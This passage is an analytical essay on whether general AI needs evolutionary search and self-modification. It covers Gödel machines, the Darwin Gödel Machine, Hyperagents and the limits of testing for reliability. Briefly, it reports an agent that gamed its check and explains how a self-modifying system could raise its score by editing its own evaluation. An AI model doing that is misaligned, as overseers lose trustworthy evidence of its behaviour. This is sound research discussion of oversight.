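Evolutionary search might still be necessary if designers couldn't work out what a general intelligence needs. The computer scientist Jeff Clune makes this case in *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms. He describes mainstream research as a manual approach in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, and somebody later has to combine them into one machine. His deliberately partial list of possible blocks has more than 50 entries, including attention mechanisms, planning algorithms,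 causal reasoning and various kinds of memory. Just 50 blocks, each either included or left out, would allow about 10^15 combinations, and a block that works well with some others may work badly with the rest.

An AI-generating algorithm would learn both the building blocks of intelligence and how to combine them. Clune divides the work into searching for network architectures, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the tasks and environments in which a system learns. He considers the last the hardest. Rewarding intelligence from the start would not work. If bacteria were selected by their scores on IQ tests, for example, they would all fail, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

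One early attempt at generating environments is POET, which Clune helped to develop. It evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated agents that have to cross them, and periodically moves agents from one course to another. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report that agents trained this way eventually solve courses that agents trained directly on those courses can't. They also expect POET to run out of novelty once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its designers allowed for.

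Clune bases his case partly on evolution and partly on the history of machine learning. Researchers used to design the features that let a vision program recognise edges and textures, but from around 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. He thinks his approach is more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, but he is highly uncertain and thinks either could.

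In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that methods that can use increasing amounts of computation have outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the subject. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Go programs later succeeded with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

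Sutton recommends that people stop building in what they know about the world and instead build in methods that can find it out. People still have to design those methods, as they designed the search in the chess program, so his advice leaves a role for design. He acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. His examples are good evidence that people can't write out the contents of an intelligent mind, but much weaker evidence that people can't write the procedure that learns those contents.

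So far, combining the building blocks has also been less difficult than Clune's list suggests. In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, which consists mainly of one kind of block repeated many times. Through training, models built on it acquired some ability to plan and to reason about causes without a separate component for each. This supports Clune's view of learning but counts against the need for an automated search over designs.

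### Who designs the learner?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the comparison with evolution itself in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The comparison is tempting because both cases have two layers. Natural selection shaped the brain, and gradient training shapes a network. Byrnes argues that the analogy works only if AGI development has three features:

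- People run an automated outer search that finds an inner algorithm.
- The outer search does most of the real design work, so people don't know how the inner algorithm works.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI and can do its thinking without the outer search still running.

Byrnes doubts that all three will hold. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, and learning within a person's lifetime to the training run. On this view, nothing inside the machine corresponds to evolution, because engineers do the design work that evolution did for humans.

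His main reason is that automated search suits algorithms that need little computation, since it has to run them many times, and that are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs meets both conditions, but a powerful learning algorithm meets neither. One run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each run takes two weeks, trying a million candidates one after another would take about 38,000 years. The principles behind such an algorithm, such as gradient descent, are also simple enough for people to discover.

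One objection is that researchers already train systems to become better learners. Byrnes replies that, as far as he knows, such work only adjusts settings within an algorithm that people designed. Another is that if simple learning algorithms were enough, they should have produced a technological civilisation long before humans. He answers that an AI has a culture full of ideas to learn from at the start, which early humans lacked.

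Language models are a harder case for Byrnes. A trained model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Gradient training produced this ability without anyone writing the procedure. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learns in a sense, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Later models do much more within a single prompt, so his doubt now looks weaker. His prediction about the outer layer has held up better, since people still designed the training method.

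His argument does not apply to trial and error in the broad sense. He lists it among the normal methods of engineering, along with studying the brain and testing hypotheses, and he expects programmers to use it when choosing what to reward.

### Getting beyond what people already know

Another argument for trial and error is based on the limits of human data. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to people but that people can still learn from. A model trained once on a fixed dataset eventually produces nothing new to an observer who has fully learned the data. To go further, a system has to guess, test its guesses against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do.

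Hughes and colleagues object to relying on fixed data on practical grounds. They accept that it could be enough in principle, since any superhuman system will have consumed some total amount of data by the end of its training, and somebody could have assembled it all beforehand. But they think this would be very inefficient, because people rarely keep full records of how ideas and inventions develop.

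Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use history to argue that people needed experiments to move beyond earlier ways of thinking. An AI trained on the human thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Their modern example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

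Both papers are about going beyond human ability. AGI that only matches skilled humans may need less trial and error, and Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities at a competent level. Some new knowledge also follows from old knowledge. A new theorem is already implicit in known axioms, so a system could find it without observing anything, although it would probably try many failed proofs first. But somebody has to test a new drug to find out whether it works.

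The trials in this argument are also experiments that the system carries out, as human scientists do without being bred for the purpose. Even if AI needs to learn from experience, that doesn't mean it needs a population of competing variants.

Experience alone has a mixed record too. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered Go, chess and many video games but didn't move from closed problems with clear rewards to open-ended ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Human text helped AI systems handle open-ended problems because it covers an enormous range of subjects.

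### What the record supports

Today's leading general-purpose models came from a combination of methods:

| What went into them | Where it came from | Trial and error involved |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training method | Human researchers | Experiments that people chose |
| Broad knowledge and language | Gradient training on human text | Calculated corrections to one network |
| Much of the recent gain in solving hard problems | Reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and code | The model's own attempts, scored automatically or by people |

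Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of AI training since 2024. Silver and Sutton quote a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that a model given the right incentives developed advanced problem-solving strategies without being explicitly taught them. But such training generally starts from a model that has already learned from a great deal of human text.

For evolutionary search, this record supports only the weakest version of the claim, that it is one route among several, and it didn't produce the leading models. The practical version has more support if trial and error includes research and reinforcement learning. Nobody derived these systems from a theory of intelligence, and it is hard to see how researchers could have built them without trying many designs. But the same is true of most engineering, so this version gives no special reason to expect the result to be uncontrollable.

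Human text is the product of evolved brains and thousands of years of trial and error, as a defender of the search claim could reply. But bridges and pocket calculators depend on the same history, so this reply makes the claim true of everything people make. A model that learns from the results of those trials also doesn't have to repeat them.

The results so far don't settle the question. Present methods may stall before they reach AGI, and Clune predicted in 2019 that the manual approach would lead in the near to middle term before fully learned systems overtook it. His own approach has also moved closer to current practice. In the summary of a later talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he names unsupervised pre-training (learning from data without labelled answers) as a likely essential ingredient.

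David Silver is now testing a purer approach. He told an audience in Heidelberg, Physics World reported, that giving AI existing human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn for itself. He has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around one billion dollars, according to *learning from experience* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says the company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, and its hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles is not evidence that the approach works.

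If Silver succeeds, he will have shown that a general system can be built without human text. He won't have shown that trial and error is the only practical route, because engineers would have designed the learning algorithm and other companies could continue using text. That claim would gain real support if models built on human text stopped improving well short of AGI while systems that learned from their own trials kept improving.

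## Systems that rewrite themselves

Engineers who found a generally intelligent program by search could run it unchanged. But the claim that search can produce such a program usually includes self-modification, which makes checking for errors harder. How much harder depends on what the system can change, how long the changes last, and how much of the process runs without people.

### What a system can change

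An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools and controls what happens next. Either part can change:

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The current output | A model corrects a mistake in its draft answer | Until the task ends |
| Memory, instructions or tools | An agent writes itself a tool for searching code | Until someone or something removes it |
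| Weights | A model trains on its own successful answers | In all later use, unless engineers restore an old copy |
| The procedure that makes or judges changes | An agent rewrites the instructions it follows when editing itself | In all later changes |

Self-modification here means a lasting change to the system, so correcting a draft doesn't count. Ren and colleagues describe updates to the model as slower but more stable, and updates to the scaffold as faster and usually easier to reverse. Scaffold changes are also easier to inspect, because they are ordinary code and text.

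When a system changes one of its tools, a fault spoils the tasks that use that tool. Changing the procedure it uses to judge changes carries a different risk, because a fault there can let many other faults through.

People can also take part at any stage, by proposing a change, judging it, or deciding whether to keep it. If an agent drafts new tools and an engineer approves each one, the checking is much like ordinary code review.

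A program can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection. The code changes each time, but the algorithm stays the same.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a self-rewriting system accepts a change only after proving that it will help. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes this design in detail. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

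The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, and could be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its goal. The goal is to maximize utility, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

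utility = expected value of *r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*).

The machine then improves itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that running this rewrite immediately would give higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

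The comparison in step 2 is demanding because leaving the software alone also means continuing to search for rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 units of reward but delete the code that was about to find another rewrite worth 20. The machine couldn't prove that the first rewrite was better than continuing to search, so it wouldn't make the change. This is why Schmidhuber could show that every rewrite the machine accepts is the best available, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

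The machine also can't produce an invalid proof, because none of the six instructions it uses to build proofs can add a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms. In theory, then, a system can rewrite all of its own code and still have to pass a check before every change. The check is only as good as the axioms and the stated goal, and a proof that a successor is useful by that standard doesn't prove that it is safe.

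Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. One limit comes from Gödel's own proof that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore improvements that would work but that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, writing that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much about it either. But engineers regularly adopt improvements without a proof, because they worked when tried.

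A more ordinary obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. Searching all possible proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. With ten choices at each step, there are 10^30 possible proofs of 30 steps, about as many as there are strings in the 100-bit problem. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries short programs that write proofs, which finds some long proofs much sooner. However, its guarantee covers only how the search time grows with the size of the problem, up to constant factors that could be enormous in practice.

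Supplying the axioms is even harder. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool for running tests sounds like a helpful addition to a coding agent but may confuse an agent that works best with a different tool. The effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. Nobody knows how to write axioms about the model's billions of weights that could be used to prove whether the tool would help.

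### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment. It changes its own code, tests the result on programming tasks, and keeps a record of what worked. Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu led the project, and Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, was one of its senior authors.

The system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The agents can change only their own Python code, which contains their instructions, tools and ways of working. The model's weights stay the same. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files.

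All working agents go into an archive, which at first contains only the starting agent. Each round then has five steps:

1. Choice of parent: the system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Diagnosis: a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
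3. Self-edit: the parent carries out the suggestion on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test: the child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually goes on to 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents face 200 in total.
5. Admission: the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

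1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. The weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to be chosen, so this weighting stops the search from always returning to the highest-scoring agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix problems reported in real Python software. Polyglot consists mainly of smaller programming exercises in several languages. The researchers also ran versions with parts removed:

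| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, a bad edit that leaves the agent working becomes the starting point for all later edits. The archive lets the search go back to an earlier agent, or continue from a weak one that turns out to be useful. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents.

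Self-modification made a smaller difference. When the starting agent made every edit, the best score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the editor improving. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000. A longer run with the fixed editor might have closed some of the gap, although its progress had slowed early.

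The share of new agents that could still edit code is better evidence that the agents improved at editing themselves. On SWE-bench, this share was 51.3% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Almost half of the full system's attempts still produced an agent that could not continue the process, but a simple test filtered these agents out.

The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. Some drop is normal when researchers pick the best of many agents on a small test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

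The improvements were sensible and familiar. Agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific pieces of text. They made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best. One edit added a check that rejected solutions that were empty or changed only test files. The best agent performed about as well on SWE-bench as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced.

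Some of these gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. In the corresponding test on Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot result gives little support for general improvement, although the researchers treat both results as evidence of it.

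The system never controlled its own evaluation. People wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't edit them. The benchmark, the diagnosis step and the language models also stayed fixed. Agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change so that researchers could trace or reverse it. Turing compared a similar arrangement, with a fixed layer above the part that learns, to a constitution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems keep a permanently unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

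So far, designers of self-modifying systems have not had to give up an outside check, but such a check can still be inadequate. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations. In a separate experiment, an agent found a way to game its check.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how useful it will be as a parent. Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks and its three children solve 30%, 35% and 40%. Agent B solves only 35%, but its three children solve 45%, 50% and 55%. B looks like the better parent because its children score higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine would still be more likely to choose A, since A's own score is higher and both have the same number of children.

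Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025 to try to correct this. It estimates an agent's promise from the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem behind the method, which says that under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a practical system has to estimate it from the ones already tested.

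The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time, according to its developers. They also evolved an agent with a small model, GPT-5-mini, and then ran it with the larger GPT-5 on another set of software problems, where it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents.

The change makes the search more efficient, but people still decide what counts as success. An agent now has more descendants if its existing ones do well, which still means solving the benchmark's tasks.

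### Letting the system edit its editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task. An agent that becomes better at programming may therefore also become better at editing itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry wouldn't help an agent find faults in its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to deal with this. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that edits both parts. It can therefore change how it looks for improvements, including the diagnosis step, which people had set and the original system could not change.

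On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one, raising the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. The other tasks were further from programming. In one, an agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In another, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median test score:

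| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system found reward functions that made the robot jump, while the version adapted by hand often produced ones that only made it stand tall. But the two versions' scores didn't differ by a statistically significant amount on either task. The results suggest that a system can replace some human work on the improvement procedure, but they don't show that it does the work better.

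The rise from 0 to 0.710 also exaggerates what the system learned. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early progress was learning the right one. Predicting acceptance at random would score about 0.5.

They also tested whether the editor itself had improved. They took hyperagents that had evolved on the first two tasks and gave them a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each editor had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and couldn't change itself during the test. The original editor's median improvement was zero. The evolved editors improved the grader substantially, and almost all of the benefit came from the editing part of the program. Changes the hyperagents had made to themselves included a lasting memory and a way to track performance across generations.

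This is the most direct evidence here that a system has become better at improving systems, an idea Yampolskiy called purely theoretical in 2015. But the starting grader also scored 0 because of its output format, so an editor that had only learned to fix formats could have looked much better than the original.

Hyperagents still have fixed parts. The language models, the tasks and the methods of evaluation didn't change, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues tried letting the system revise that rule, but they describe the results as preliminary. They also say their experiments don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

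A system that could edit its own evaluation could raise its score by making the test easier, and the score would then no longer show whether a change was an improvement. Even developers who care only about performance therefore have a reason to keep evaluation out of the system's reach. Anyone who argues that self-improvement must eventually escape all fixed checks needs to explain how the system would still recognize improvements after escaping them.

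### Why earlier programs stalled

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to launch AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its topics. Attempts to build self-improving programs were so disappointing that some researchers began to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, explains it as the view that a machine can't improve itself without limit, based on decades of learning systems that "ran out of steam".

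The most famous examples were two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. His Automated Mathematician, or AM, used rules of thumb to propose mathematical ideas and judge which were interesting. Its successor, Eurisko, could also change the rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well at first and then slowed down.

Hall suggests that search was part of the problem. Each new structure a program builds can combine with the others, so the number of combinations to try grows quickly. Unless the program also gets better at choosing among them, it spends more and more time on useless ones. Genetic programming seemed to reach the same kind of limit.

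Another explanation concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some answers over others. A learner that assumes every relationship is a straight line can find the line from two points, but it will never discover a curve. Critics of self-improvement argue that all learners face a trade-off, in which strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow and weak ones make it too slow for hard problems.

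Eurisko also depended on its user. Ren and colleagues, citing a 1987 observation by Schmidhuber, note that a person had to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules. Without that person's judgment, the program had no reliable way to distinguish improvements from other changes.

Self-improvement can also have diminishing returns. Yampolskiy describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, which can also make other programs faster. Applied to itself, it might produce a version that is 20% faster. A second application might add 3%, and after a few more the gains would stop. If every gain is 15% as large as the one before, the gains add up to no more than 20/(1 − 0.15), or about 23.5%, however many times the compiler runs.

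The optimistic argument assumes that the gains don't shrink. Yampolskiy cites a version by David Chalmers, in which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the system is almost 11 times as capable after 25 generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so we can't tell from one successful self-improvement which series we are in.

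Hall didn't think the earlier failures proved the bootstrap fallacy. He argued that evolution also faced a growing number of combinations and should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so some way of keeping the search manageable must exist. He found the example of science more convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and often stop accepting new ideas, but the scientific community keeps learning and developing better methods. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can build a community of such machines.

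That argument makes continued improvement plausible, but science has gained from more scientists, better instruments and a lot of money, so it is not a closed system improving itself by thought alone. Hall himself expected the dependence on a community to slow any takeoff. He also predicted that early human-level AI would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which now looks like a poor guess.

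### Whether the new systems stall

Language models remove some of the obstacles that stopped AM and Eurisko. They generate sensible edits, and benchmarks score the results without a person watching every step, as in AlphaEvolve. This has made self-modifying programs practical for some tasks, though they now have different limits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can give its language model better tools but can't improve the model's understanding, and its developers say that the model's abilities limit the whole system. The benchmark is another limit, because an agent that has solved every task gets no further guidance about what to improve. The developers left open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains. Eighty rounds are too few to show whether the process could go on indefinitely or would soon have stopped.

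Like AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine works only on tasks that people choose. Zhang and colleagues propose letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. The search could then keep improving the agents after they had mastered the first set of tasks, but checking would be harder because designers would have to judge performance on tasks they hadn't chosen.

Changing the model would remove another limit. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs and train new language models, but they didn't try this because training is expensive. Each trial would also take far longer than editing a tool, and it would produce new weights that nobody could review the way they review code.

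### Self-improvement with people in the loop

AI companies already have the computers to train new models, and they can use their current models to help. Yampolskiy calls improvement direct if the system makes all the changes itself, and indirect if humans or other AI systems share the work. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small example of indirect improvement, because Gemini models helped find it.

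A one-time 1% saving in training time is real feedback, but it is too weak to make improvement accelerate. For that, a better model has to speed up research enough to produce the next gain sooner, even as the remaining problems get harder.

Looking at how much of the work AI does makes it easy to overestimate the feedback. If AI took over a quarter of the work in a research project and finished it instantly, the other three quarters would take as long as before, so the project would run only a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time. If the slowest step is waiting for a large training run, faster programming may make little difference.

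The effect could also be larger than this sum implies, because cheap AI labour might let researchers try many ideas they would otherwise never have had time for. The useful measurements are therefore how quickly complete research projects produce results, and whether each generation of models shortens the time to the next by more than the previous one did. We could watch the share of code or experiments produced by AI rise for years without learning either.

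Indirect improvement also gives people more opportunities to check the system than the original argument implies. A company can test a new model before using it to build another, stop if the results look bad, and keep the old version. These checks are less useful if people approve changes too quickly to understand them, or if the tests miss important faults.

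## What testing can show about a system that keeps changing

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files, and engineers want to know whether it will ever delete something it should keep. They give it a folder of invoices, ask it to free some disk space, and count it as a failure if any invoice disappears. This is a hand-written check, because its designers fixed the conditions in advance. A pass is good evidence about the agent's later work only if:

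- somebody thought of the situation that would bring out a fault,
- somebody knew the correct verdict for that situation, and
- the agent behaves in use as it did in the test.

In much of engineering, nobody has to think of every situation, because results from one test carry over to others. For example, a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software doesn't allow this reasoning, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much measurable stress. An agent might keep every invoice in the test and later delete the tax records because their folder is called "temp". If it has since taught itself to move files between servers, it can also lose them in ways that weren't possible when the engineers wrote the test.

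It may also be unclear whether the agent has made a mistake. Suppose it copies 400 invoices into a database and deletes the originals. This breaks the engineers' rule, but the accountants may prefer it. Unforeseen behaviour is easy to judge when one rule covers every case, as "no overlap" does for circles packed into a square, but nobody has a comparable definition of good file management.

Finally, the agent may behave differently after the test because it has changed its own code or its surroundings have changed. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused an unchanged navigation unit from Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no harder on the unit than the old one, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight.

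### What a clean record shows

Engineers can avoid having to imagine situations by drawing trials at random from real use and counting the failures. Suppose the system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

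(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers then need over half as many trials again.

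Now suppose the system rewrites itself after every 1,000 trials and results from old versions don't count. The upper bound on the current version's failure rate falls to 0.3% just before each rewrite, then the count restarts from zero. After a thousand versions, the versions have together passed a million trials without a failure, but the bound for the current one never falls below 0.3%. The true failure rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the testers can't show it.

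A thousand good versions in a row are some evidence that the process producing them is good. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar case, a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next project fails is therefore 1 in 12 after 10 successes and about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000. But the formula applies only if every project has the same chance of success, which may not be true of a system that learns to make larger changes to itself. It also requires knowing that the earlier versions were good, and passing 1,000 trials, as each of them did, does not establish that.

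A stronger reply is that developers can test AI systems quickly. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 3 million trials may take only hours if each takes a few seconds and a program can judge the result. Developers can also stop a system from changing until they have finished testing it. The figure of 1,000 trials per version is only an example.

Being able to run trials easily helps less with long or unusual work. If an expert needs an hour to judge each result, 3 million results take about 1,500 working years. Trials that act on the real world can't run much faster than the events they involve. Random samples of past use also leave out the new situations a system will meet as it learns to do new things.

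### Very high reliability

Engineers met these problems long before modern AI, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A requirement often quoted for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing a similar requirement would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Butler and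 Finelli added that if the chance of failure changes during a flight, testing takes even longer, because testers have to estimate it at each point in time.

They also examined whether debugging could shorten the wait. In one experiment, a program still failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug. It failed on 11% after they removed the second, 0.26% after the third, and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

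Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters in a single copy, but if a million copies run all the time, it causes about 200 errors a year.

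Repairs can also add faults. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large programs reach a point where another repair is as likely to reduce their reliability as to increase it. When a system edits itself, every edit carries this risk, even one meant as an improvement.

The software may still have been good. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a target of at most three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have known in advance that the switches would meet it. On their calculation, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as experience with very similar designs.

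Aviation authorities responded by setting no numerical target for software errors in the guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote, because no available method could support one. They asked for good engineering practice instead. The difficulty remains in later standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

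These results support the claim that checks can't hold an evolved AI to its intended behaviour, but they show the same problem in programs that had specifications and that people designed line by line. Testing can't prove extreme reliability, and if that were a reason never to build something, it would have ruled out computer-controlled aircraft. A self-modifying AI is harder to check because when it changes, engineers may have to discard evidence they already had.

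### When old evidence still counts

How much they have to give up depends on the change. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that if two versions of a model give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong. The new version's error rate can therefore differ from the old one's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

Suppose a fraud detector makes mistakes on at most 0.1% of payments, and an updated version gives a different answer on 0.05% of them. The new version's error rate is then at most 0.15%, which can be worked out without anyone checking a payment. Balachandran tested this method on 785 pairs of old and new models. It cleared 56% of harmless updates without any human verdicts, and for many of the others people had to judge only a sample of the disagreements.

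This is probably the best answer to the assumption that every change makes earlier test results worthless. But it works when answers can be compared directly, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". An agent that writes emails will word almost every message differently from its predecessor, and Balachandran doesn't claim any guarantee for open-ended output that somebody has to judge. Showing that two versions disagree less than once in a million inputs still takes about 3 million inputs, although nobody has to mark the answers. And if each of 100 updates is allowed to be 0.05 percentage points worse than the version before it, the last version could be 5 points worse than the first, unless developers also compare those two.

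Littlewood and colleagues studied replacements that engineers believe to be improvements, such as a new emergency shutdown system for a reactor. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The researchers calculated the highest expected failure rate that fits those beliefs:

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Highest expected failure rate |
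|---|---|
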